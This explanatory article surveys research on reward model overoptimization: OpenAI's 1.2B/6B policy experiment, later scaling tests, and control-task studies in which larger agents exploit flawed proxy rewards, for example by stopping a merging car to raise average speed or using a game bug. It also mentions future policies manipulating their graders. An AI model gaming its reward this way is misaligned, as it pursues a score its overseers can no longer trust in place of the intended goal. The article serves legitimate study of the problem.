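# How policy size and capability affect the exploitation of reward models

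## Policies, reward models and how exploitation is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of what the models write. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one component of post-training, the work that developers do on a language model after it has learned to predict text.

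Reward models make mistakes that a policy can exploit. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarize Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that their reward models were biased towards long summaries. The researchers had people improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) preferred it only 62.6% of the time. A policy trained against such a reward model can raise its score by writing more, whether or not the summaries get better.

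If the reward model stays the same, a stronger policy could make this kind of exploitation start sooner or go further, because it may be quicker to find whatever the reward model overrates. But it may also have more ways to raise its score by real improvement. Experiments have given conflicting results, partly because researchers measured different things.

### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

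The procedure starts with comparisons. In the summarization work, a labeler read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better one, and the team gathered about 65,000 such choices. The reward model was itself a language model, with an added output layer that produces a single number r(x, y) for a post x and a summary y. For each comparison, training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) ),

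where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores one point higher than the other, the reward model in effect gives a 73% chance that a person would prefer it; a lead of two points means 88%. Only differences enter the loss. Adding five points to every score would leave all the predictions as they were, so the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary, which matters later when its scores have to stand beside another model's.

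In reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy gave an answer a much higher probability than the initial policy did. The penalty discourages the policy from producing kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training.

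Best-of-n sampling is simpler. It leaves the policy's parameters alone, draws n answers to the same question, and keeps the one with the highest score. Because nothing but n changes, the method lends itself to exact analysis, and OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it for that reason. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.)

### How far the policy has moved

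Both methods make some answers more likely than they were. The usual measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the optimized policy π from the starting policy π₀, or KL distance for short:

KL = average over answers y from π of log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The distance is in nats if the logarithms are natural. A distance of zero means the policy has not changed. At 3 nats, the optimized policy's answers are typically about 20 times as probable as they were under the initial policy, since e³ is about 20.

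For best-of-n there is a standard formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

The KL distance between best-of-n sampling and the starting policy can be derived by ranking all possible answers by score. Let u, between 0 and 1, be the share of the starting policy's answers that score below a given one. The starting policy spreads its answers evenly over u, whereas the best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL distance is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under the best-of-n density. Under that density, log u averages −1/n, so the KL distance is log n − (n−1)/n.

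For n = 64, log 64 is 4.16 and 63/64 is 0.98, so the distance is about 3.2 nats. The distance grows only with the logarithm of n, so going much further this way takes many more samples. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats takes around 60,000 samples per question.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most pick the better output every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when each possible answer is so improbable that the n draws are unlikely to contain the same one twice. This is a reasonable assumption for long answers, but not for single-letter answers to multiple-choice questions.

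### Proxy reward and gold reward

The score that a policy optimizes is the proxy reward. It can come from a reward model, a judge model, a formula or a test suite. To find out whether a rise in this score reflects a real improvement, an experimenter needs a second measurement that the policy does not optimize. This second measurement, which the experimenter treats as the truth, is the gold reward.

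Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. Researchers call it overoptimization when a policy is still being optimized for the proxy reward but the gold reward, here the labelers' judgment, has stopped rising or begun to fall.

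Human labels cost too much for the hundreds of measurements needed to plot a careful curve. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced human labelers with a large reward model. This gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels and held back the rest for testing. They then optimized the policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the gold model is much larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. They also flipped a quarter of the labels in some of their runs, because human annotators typically agree with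 each other only 60 to 75% of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, still used this setup, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

If the gold and proxy models share an error, both scores rise when the policy exploits it, so the exploitation looks like an improvement. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their setting might not carry over to real ones. They leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

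The KL distance at which gold reward peaks depends on the reward model as well as the policy. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL distance or the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, whichever is smaller. Once the KL distance passes the limit set by the data, moving the policy further from its starting point no longer increases the attainable gain. Gold reward may therefore peak at different KL distances for two policies only because they were trained against different reward models.

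### Four measurements of exploitation

From here on, exploitation means any gain in proxy reward that is not matched by a gain in gold reward, even if gold reward does not fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example in which an automatic process rewrote a system's instructions to raise its scores from a judge model. One rewrite adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, and the pass rate on a measure of reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

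The proxy–gold gap puts a number on this:

gap = (rise in proxy reward) − (rise in gold reward),

with both rises counted from the starting policy. Counting from the start keeps out errors that were there already. If a reward model overrates one policy's answers by 0.4 points before any optimization, those 0.4 points tell us about the reward model's accuracy on that policy and nothing about what optimization did. The two rewards must also share a scale, because, as Wahi points out, the gap changes with the units. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to unit variance, and recalibrated the proxies against the gold model's graded preferences.

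A claim that stronger policies exploit a reward model more, or less, could be based on the gap between the reward model's score and the gold reward. It could also be based on the gold reward before optimization, how much gold reward the policy gains up to its peak, or how early the peak comes. These measures can change independently. The invented figures below compare two policies optimized against the same reward model, with both rewards on the same scale.

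| | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward at the start | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gold reward at its peak | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Gain up to the peak | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| KL distance at the peak | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| Training step at the peak | 400 | 250 |
| Proxy reward gained by the peak | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Gold reward at the end | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Rise in gold reward, start to end | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Rise in proxy reward, start to end | 2.0 | 1.7 |
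| Proxy–gold gap at the end | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The stronger policy finishes with much better answers. Even after overoptimization, it scores 1.2, above the weaker policy's best score, but the gap is 1.5 points for both policies. Gao and colleagues reported roughly the same pattern for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy produced better answers, and the gaps were nearly equal.

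The stronger policy also gained less on the way to its peak, 0.5 points against 0.8. A policy that starts out good has less room for its gold reward to improve, so one would expect a smaller gain even with a perfect reward model, and the smaller gain isn't by itself evidence of exploitation. Ratios have the same problem. The gain in gold reward is a quarter of the proxy gain for the weaker policy and only about an eighth for the stronger one, so a report that gave only this ratio would make the stronger policy look twice as bad, even though the gap between proxy and gold reward is the same for both. It is safest to have both complete reward curves, not just a figure computed from them.

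### What "sooner" means

Training steps, KL distance and proxy reward gained are all valid measures of how early a policy peaks, but they give different comparisons. In the table, the stronger policy peaks at training step 250 and the weaker one at step 400. Both peak at the same KL distance. The stronger policy also peaks after a smaller gain in proxy reward, though this difference is smaller than the difference in steps.

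Counting training steps is useful for deciding when to stop a run, but the count also depends on the learning rate and on how fast a given policy changes per step, and best-of-n has no training steps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) counts in steps and finds that the largest policy peaked earliest.

KL distance removes the differences in speed. Gao and colleagues found that it gives clean trends within one method of optimization, but they warn against using it to compare methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect. A policy can change in ways that increase KL distance without affecting either reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior a great deal while adding little KL distance. I think a weaker form of the same concern applies to comparing policies of different sizes, since each one's distance is measured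 from its own starting point.

The third option is proxy reward gained, which has the advantage of being the quantity the optimizer directly increases. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike than when plotted against KL. The drawback is that a policy with little room to improve may also have less proxy reward to gain, so it may appear to peak early on this measure for that reason alone.

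### Size and capability

Policy size is the number of parameters in the policy. Capability is how well the policy performs tasks, and it depends on training, tools and running time as well as on size. Larger policies are often more capable, but a much smaller policy can outperform a larger one. In the summarization experiments, people preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. They preferred the output of a model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, 43% of the time.

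Running time can have a similar effect. WebGPT was an OpenAI model that answered questions using a web browser, and its best-of-64 version outperformed the version trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests this may be partly because 64 attempts let it visit many more websites. Comparisons of small and large policies may therefore be a poor guide to policies that have become more capable through better training or more attempts.

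Comparisons of policy size can mislead when the reward model's size changes too. Stiennon and colleagues found that their 6.7-billion-parameter policy beat their 1.3-billion-parameter one at summarization when both had learned from human feedback. But they made each policy the same size as its reward model, so the larger policy also trained against a larger and more accurate reward model. Their result doesn't show how the larger policy would have behaved if trained against the smaller one.

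## The 2022 OpenAI experiment with 1.2B and 6B policies

Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size, a comparison missing from the summarization work. The 6B policy wrote better answers from the start and improved less with optimization, but it did not overoptimize more. Their paper covers this comparison only briefly and is mostly about how the reward model's size and training data affect overoptimization.

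### The setup

Both policies started as models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series of language models, introduced in 2020. OpenAI first trained each one to imitate human-written answers to a broad range of instructions. It had collected these answers for InstructGPT, an earlier model trained with RLHF.

The gold model was InstructGPT's 6B reward model. In each pair of answers, the researchers always marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Real preference data is noisier, because human labelers sometimes pick the answer they would normally like less. The researchers also trained two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance, and left them out.

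In one example from the paper, a 12-million-parameter proxy selected among the 1.2B policy's answers to a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. From ten samples, it picked "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. From 30,000 samples, it picked a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic like this, and a clean trend appears only in the average over many questions.

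For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues used PPO with no KL penalty. They had tried various penalties with a 1.2B policy and a 1.2B reward model. At a given KL distance, a penalty raised the proxy reward but left the gold reward unchanged, which widened the gap between them. Its effect on the gold reward was like that of stopping training earlier. The researchers trust this result less than their others because it seemed sensitive to the training settings. Even without the penalty, PPO limits how much a policy can change between updates, which slows its movement away from the starting policy.

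OpenAI compared the 1.2B and 6B policies against a 12M reward model and again against a 3B one, which is 250 times larger. The results were similar with both reward models.

The paper does not make clear whether both policies were optimized against the same reward model. It specifies only that the reward model's size stayed constant, and it describes the training comparisons as pairs of answers from "the policy". If the researchers trained a new reward model on each policy's answers, then the reward model changed along with the policy, and the 6B policy's reward model learned from better answers.

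### What differed between the two policies

Before optimization, the 6B policy's answers had higher gold scores than the 1.2B policy's. As the researchers had expected, the 6B policy's gold reward then rose less before peaking. The difference is clearest with best-of-n.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both policies, although the researchers had also expected the larger one to overoptimize substantially faster. When they made the reward model smaller, gold reward peaked at a shorter KL distance, and a larger policy might have had the same effect.

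The proxy–gold gaps in reinforcement learning were almost equal too. Since the 6B policy's gold reward rose less, its proxy reward must also have risen less, by about the same amount. The 6B policy was therefore apparently no better at raising its proxy reward, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that larger policies search harder for a reward model's mistakes. However, it got less real improvement for about the same amount of exploitation.

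This reasoning assumes that both rewards are measured from each policy's own starting point. One plot in the paper resets every run to zero, but the paper does not specify whether the gap calculation does the same, so the gaps may include errors from before optimization.

Measured in training steps, the 6B policy presumably overoptimized later than the 1.2B policy. Both peaked at almost the same KL distance, but the 6B policy had moved a shorter distance after the same number of steps. The delay may have been modest, because KL distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the 6B policy's distance had been 20% smaller at every step, for example, it would have needed about 12% more steps to reach the peak. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by contrast, the largest policy peaked earliest.

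For best-of-n, the researchers calculated the KL distances with the standard formula, which depends only on n, rather than measuring them. Two policies that peak at the same calculated distance have therefore peaked at the same n. This shows that selection began to do harm after about the same number of samples for both policies, but not that it had changed both policies equally.

The formula is also only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved. If the 6B policy produces duplicate samples more often than the 1.2B policy, perhaps on questions with short answers, its true KL distance at the same n will be smaller.

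### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues fitted simple curves to the rise and fall of gold reward. They wrote them in terms of d = √KL, because KL distance behaves like a squared distance. With R for the rise in gold reward since the start, the curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. In the best-of-n curve, α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how quickly the improvement fades and reverses.

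The researchers found these forms empirically rather than deriving them from theory. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results of a new experiment well, with n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory curve for the proxy reward.

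The peak of the best-of-n curve is where its slope, α − 2βd, equals zero:

d* = α/2β.

Putting this back into the curve gives the height of the peak:

R(d*) = α²/2β − α²/4β = α²/4β.

(One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the position of the peak, not its height.)

The peak's height also equals αd*/2, so if two policies peak at the same d* and one gains less, that policy must have a smaller α. Its β must be smaller by the same factor, because otherwise its d* would be different. The whole curve is therefore lower in proportion: if the larger policy gains 60% as much at the peak, it gains 60% as much at every other distance.

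The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. The last column shows what would happen if α alone were smaller.

| | Smaller policy | Larger policy, both coefficients smaller | Larger policy, only α smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| β | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| d at the peak | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| KL distance at the peak | 4 nats | 4 nats | 1.44 nats |
| Samples at the peak (n) | about 147 | about 147 | about 10 |
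| Gain in gold reward at the peak | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Gain in gold reward at 9 nats | 0.75 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

If only α shrank, gold reward would peak after about 10 samples instead of 147, and by 9 nats the answers would be worse than the unoptimized ones. The researchers had expected this early overoptimization from a larger policy. Their results look more like the middle column, where the larger policy gains less and also loses less after the peak.

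The same holds for the reinforcement learning curve. It peaks where log d* = α/β − 1, at a height of βd*. Because the position of the peak depends only on the ratio of α to β, the gain can shrink without moving the peak only if both coefficients shrink by the same factor.

In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use a single α for all reward model sizes and vary only β. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. Changing the policy's size seems instead to have rescaled the curve without changing where it peaked. This is an inference from the peaks and gains they describe, because they report how the coefficients vary with the reward model's size and data but not with policy size.

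Random error in the reward model can't explain why gold reward eventually falls. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The real share of any gain in proxy reward is then

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the variance of the noise is a third of the variance of the gold reward, three quarters of each gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Gold reward therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it never falls.

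The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher and will keep doing so after extra words stop helping. In the researchers' other experiments, optimized policies had written very long answers where short ones would have been better. On this account, the matching peaks suggest that both policies reached answers the reward model could not score reliably at about the same KL distance. The researchers' tentative explanation is that a larger policy only models the human demonstrations more accurately.

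### Reasons for caution

In a forum post about the paper, Gao and colleagues call the result on policy size "very preliminary evidence" that holds "at our scales". They tested only two policies, one five times as large as the other. Two sizes are too few to distinguish no effect from a small one, and the results don't show what happens beyond 6 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that a closer study might find trends they missed.

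The comparison is also imprecise. The paper refers to "the 6B policy run", which suggests one run per size, and its text describes the peaks and gaps as almost the same without giving numbers. Chance variation could hide a modest difference between the policies. The researchers mostly used default PPO settings and warn that other settings might produce other trends, so the 6B policy's slower movement could partly reflect the defaults. They saw visually similar results in the question-answering environment built for WebGPT, but they do not specify whether that work included policies of different sizes.

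The gold model is a further limitation. In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Gao and colleagues add that a synthetic setup can give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that it probably underestimates the effect more as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. The 3B reward model was half the size of the gold model, so its agreement with the 12M results is weaker confirmation than it seems.

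A related problem is that the 6B policy, which was as large as the gold model, may have made some mistakes subtle enough for both the proxy and the gold model to reward. If the 1.2B policy made fewer of these mistakes, the experiment would have underestimated the difference in exploitation between the two policies.

The models were also weak by later standards. Gao and colleagues distinguished the errors they studied from cases in which a policy actively manipulates the proxy. They judged their models incapable of such manipulation but thought it entirely plausible that future systems would be capable of it. They advised caution in extrapolating the fitted curves, which might break down for such systems. An experiment with GPT-3 models can't show whether a policy that figures out how its grader works would still peak at the same KL distance as a weaker one.

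### A later test of the smaller gains

Two years later, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, tested whether larger policies gain less, using a much wider range of sizes. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, they trained policies of about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a fixed reward model, once with a 32B reward model and once with a 200B one. The reward models had learned from human preferences and, for tasks with a definite answer, from labels marking answers as right or wrong.

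Hou and colleagues measured performance by accuracy on MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming) instead of using a gold reward model. With the 32B reward model, the average gain from reinforcement learning fell steadily from 4.4% for the 9B policy to 1.9% for the 200B policy.

The detailed scores for the 9B policy suggest that these gains are in percentage points. The table shows PPO runs with four sampled answers per prompt, and its last column is the plain average of the three scores.

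| 9B policy | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 32.3 |
| After, with a 9B reward model | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 35.2 |
| After, with a 32B reward model | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 36.8 |

The same policy gained about 4.5 points with the 32B reward model, close to the reported 4.4, but only 2.8 points with the 9B reward model. How much a policy improves therefore depends considerably on its reward model.

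A 32B reward model may be too small to score a 200B policy's responses well, but that can't fully explain the shrinking gains, because they also shrank with policy size when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues suggest that inaccurate reward models add noise to training.

Larger policies may also have had less room to improve. The 9B policy started with an average score of 32.3%, so its gain of 4.4 points removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points, which would remove the same share only if it had started at about 71%, more than twice the 9B policy's score. The paper lists starting scores only for the 9B policy. Unless the 200B policy started that high, it removed a smaller share of its errors, and a higher starting score does not fully explain its smaller gain.

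The benchmark results support the first half of the 2022 finding, that larger policies gain less from a fixed reward model, and extend it to 200 billion parameters. They also avoid the weaknesses of a gold reward model, since answers to these benchmarks are right or wrong. They do not test the second half, that larger policies do not overoptimize more. Hou and colleagues found that training reward kept rising after benchmark accuracy had leveled off, a sign of exploitation, but they did not break this result down by policy size or report where each policy peaked. The 200B policy could have gained less because it exploited the reward model more, or for reasons unrelated to exploitation.

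## Control tasks in which larger agents did worse

Earlier in 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) had reported the opposite result to the OpenAI experiment. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards in simulated control tasks and found that larger agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the intended reward. The intended reward fell as the networks grew in five of nine cases, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a particular size.

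In these tasks, an agent is a policy that acts repeatedly in a changing environment, as a driver does, instead of writing a single answer. The researchers wrote both rewards by hand as formulas. The flawed one is the proxy reward, and the one they call the true reward is the gold reward. Because the gold reward is a formula, it can't share a learned mistake with the proxy the way a gold reward model can.

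### Four environments and nine flawed rewards

In the traffic environment, a model of human driving controls most of the cars and the agent controls a few. The agent sets its cars' acceleration based on the positions and speeds of those cars and their neighbors. The gold reward favors short commutes and smooth driving.

The COVID environment simulates infections in a population modeled on Austin, Texas. Each day the agent sees test results, but not the true number of infections, and decides whether to raise, lower or keep the current level of restrictions, out of five levels. The gold reward balances health, economic and political costs.

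In the Atari game Riverraid, the agent flies a plane up a river and scores points by shooting enemies and getting further along. In the glucose environment, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, it chooses a dose based on the last four hours of glucose readings and doses.

The researchers built three kinds of flaws into the proxies. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. A proxy with an "ontological" flaw substitutes a different quantity meant to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope flaw measures the right kind of quantity over too small an area.

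The agents trained on each of the nine proxies had networks of different widths and depths. The number of parameters varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment. Apart from network size and learning rate, the settings were mostly those in each environment's original code.

### The highway merge

The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp. The agent controls a car trying to merge into traffic, and the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Average speed seems like a reasonable proxy for short commutes because, in ordinary driving, commutes are shorter when traffic moves faster.

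Small agents let the car on the ramp merge. The highway cars slow down to make room, which lowers the average speed a little, but every car gets through. Larger agents stop the car on the ramp, so the highway cars keep moving at full speed. The average speed rises because these cars far outnumber the stopped one, but the average commute gets longer because the stopped car never arrives.

The invented figures below show how the two measures can differ. Twenty cars are driving along a 3-kilometer stretch, and another is waiting to join them.

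| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the joining car | 24 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 24 m/s | 28.6 m/s |
| Travel time of the highway cars | 125 s | 100 s |
| Travel time of the joining car | 125 s | 1,000 s so far |
| Average travel time | 125 s | 143 s |

A stopped car has a limited effect on average speed, because its speed is zero however long it waits, but its travel time keeps growing. In this example, stopping makes the average commute longer once the car has waited more than 625 seconds. If the simulation ended after ten minutes, stopping would look better on both measures.

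### Results for all nine rewards

The table shows whether the gold reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the fall was sudden.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy reward | Kind of flaw | Gold reward fell? | Sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
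| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political costs | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

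According to the published paper's abstract, more capable agents "typically" do worse on the true reward, but that word is strong for a result found in five of nine cases. The researchers also designed the nine rewards to be exploitable, so they are not a random sample of flawed rewards. The kind of flaw seems to matter, since the true reward fell with only one of the four misweighted proxies but with three of the four ontological ones. A misweighted reward still gives some credit for every component, so an agent loses reward by giving one up entirely. With so few cases, though, this pattern could be due to chance.

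In the COVID task where the proxy reward ignored political costs, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier than smaller ones, before hospitals had begun to fill. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, so the larger agents managed the epidemic and the economy better. They did worse on the gold reward because it includes the political cost of imposing restrictions while the public sees little sign of infection.

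The glucose result also depends on which measure is treated as the true reward. The proxy was a medical measure of the patient's health risk, and the gold reward was the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger agents reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, which made the larger agents' treatment more expensive. One avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units, so the larger agents must have used a lot of extra insulin relative to the reduction in risk. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, later used the same simulator with health as the gold reward and cost as the flawed proxy. By their standard, the larger agents in the 2022 study would have been the better ones.

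Riverraid, a shooting game, gave the opposite result from the highway merge. The researchers gave the agent a "pacifist" reward for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. The gold reward was the ordinary game score. Larger agents did better on both rewards. They steered more skillfully, stayed alive longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, which more than made up for the points they lost by not shooting enemies. Some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game ran on, which earned a high pacifist reward without any progress. On the whole, though, the larger agents' extra skill also raised their game scores.

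### Phase transitions

Pan and colleagues call the sudden falls phase transitions, a physics term for changes such as water freezing at a particular temperature. They define these as "capability thresholds at which the agent's behavior qualitatively shifts", leading to a sharp drop in gold reward. A steep curve is therefore not enough without a new kind of behavior. In the highway merge, agents below the threshold merge and agents above it stop. Agents of different sizes were trained separately, so the threshold doesn't describe a change in one agent during training.

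Such thresholds make exploitation hard to predict. Someone who tested only small agents on the highway would see the car merge each time and have no reason to expect a larger agent to block the ramp. If the gold reward declined gradually, the small agents would at least show the direction of the trend. The researchers therefore proposed a detection task, in which a monitor decides whether an unfamiliar policy behaves abnormally compared with a trusted one. Their baseline detectors compare the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action.

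The change may be sudden partly because of the tasks. A car either joins the highway or doesn't, whereas an insulin dose can go up a little at a time, and in the glucose environment the gold reward fell without a phase transition. A jump can also appear when the underlying change is gradual. Suppose the chance that an agent learns to stop instead of merging rises steadily from 10% to 90% over a range of sizes. With only one or two runs at each size, the results could easily show merging up to some size and stopping beyond it. That threshold would describe those agents accurately but would be of little use for predicting where behavior would change in the next set of runs.

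### Optimization power

Pan and colleagues explain why larger agents did worse in terms of optimization power, which they define as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. Network size affects this range, as do training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The researchers varied the other three factors to check their results for size.

When agents trained for longer in Riverraid on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, the gold reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, the familiar pattern of overoptimization. Longer training exposed a problem with this proxy that increasing network size had not.

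The precision test rounded the acceleration chosen by a traffic agent to the nearest multiple of a step size. When the steps were made finer, with the network size fixed, the proxy reward stayed about the same and the gold reward fell. The observation-quality test increased the share of the population tested for COVID. The agent's proxy reward again stayed about the same, and its gold reward fell slightly. In both tests, the gap between proxy and gold reward widened because the gold reward fell. The more capable agent seems to have settled on a different behavior that earned a similar proxy reward but a lower gold reward.

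These checks suggest that forms of capability other than parameter count can also make exploitation worse. But each used a single environment, and more testing changes what the agent is told as well as what it can do. Wahi argues that a clean comparison of ways to optimize an agent must hold the environment and available actions fixed, and that any change to them counts as part of the intervention.

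*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues (2022), in which two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. If an agent can only merge more or less smoothly, the proxy (average speed) and the gold reward (commute time) may rank all its options the same way, in which case the flaw in the proxy does no damage. Once the agent can also stop on the ramp, the proxy ranks stopping above merging and the gold reward ranks it below, so the proxy becomes hackable even though neither reward function has changed.

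However, a wider range of policies doesn't have to lead to a worse outcome, because it can also contain policies that are better on both measures, as it did in the pacifist game. Wahi proves that the worst-case gap for a wider set of policies is at least as large as for any narrower set inside it, but adds that a search over the wider set may never find that worst case.

The exploit in the highway merge is simple, and a rule such as "brake on the ramp, otherwise drive" should fit into quite a small network. If so, the small agents could have represented the stopping policy, but training didn't lead them to it. Size would then have changed what the agents found rather than what they could represent. The definition of optimization power allows for this by referring to the range of policies an agent can in effect search, but it also makes optimization power hard to measure independently of the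 results it is meant to explain.

### What carries over to language models

The agents in these experiments started with random parameters, and an untrained network drives badly whatever its size. Larger agents therefore started no better than smaller ones, so having less room to improve can't explain their lower gold reward, although it might explain the 6B policy's smaller gain in the OpenAI experiment.

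The control agents' random start also limits the comparison with language models. A language model has learned to produce many kinds of text before reinforcement learning begins. Even a small one can write long or flattering answers, so a larger model may not need its extra parameters to reach the behavior that a reward model overrates. In the control tasks, size helped determine whether the agent found such behavior at all. This difference could explain why Gao and colleagues found almost equal gaps for their two language models. Alternatively, both models may have been on the same side of a threshold.

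The study also has no KL distances, because its agents had no sensible starting policy to measure from. It therefore can't show whether larger agents overoptimized at smaller distances. Later researchers have added starting policies to these environments. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a traffic policy trained to copy a few demonstrations from a model of human driving, and a pandemic policy trained to copy government strategies.

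Laidlaw and colleagues tested what such a base policy contributes. They observed that average speed and commute time are correlated when cars drive as humans do, but that the correlation breaks down when the agent's cars block the ramp, because people hardly ever stop there indefinitely. A hand-written reward can therefore fail much as a learned one does, by being accurate for ordinary behavior but wrong for behavior that only optimization produces.

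The table gives the median gold reward over five training runs. Higher (less negative) values are better. Rows with a penalty use the penalty strength that worked best.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Trained on the proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
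| Trained on the proxy, KL penalty on situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as above |
| Trained on the gold reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy left every policy worse than its base policy. In the traffic task, the gold reward was 25 times as negative as the base policy's. The language model also did worse than its base policy, so pretraining alone did not prevent the decline.

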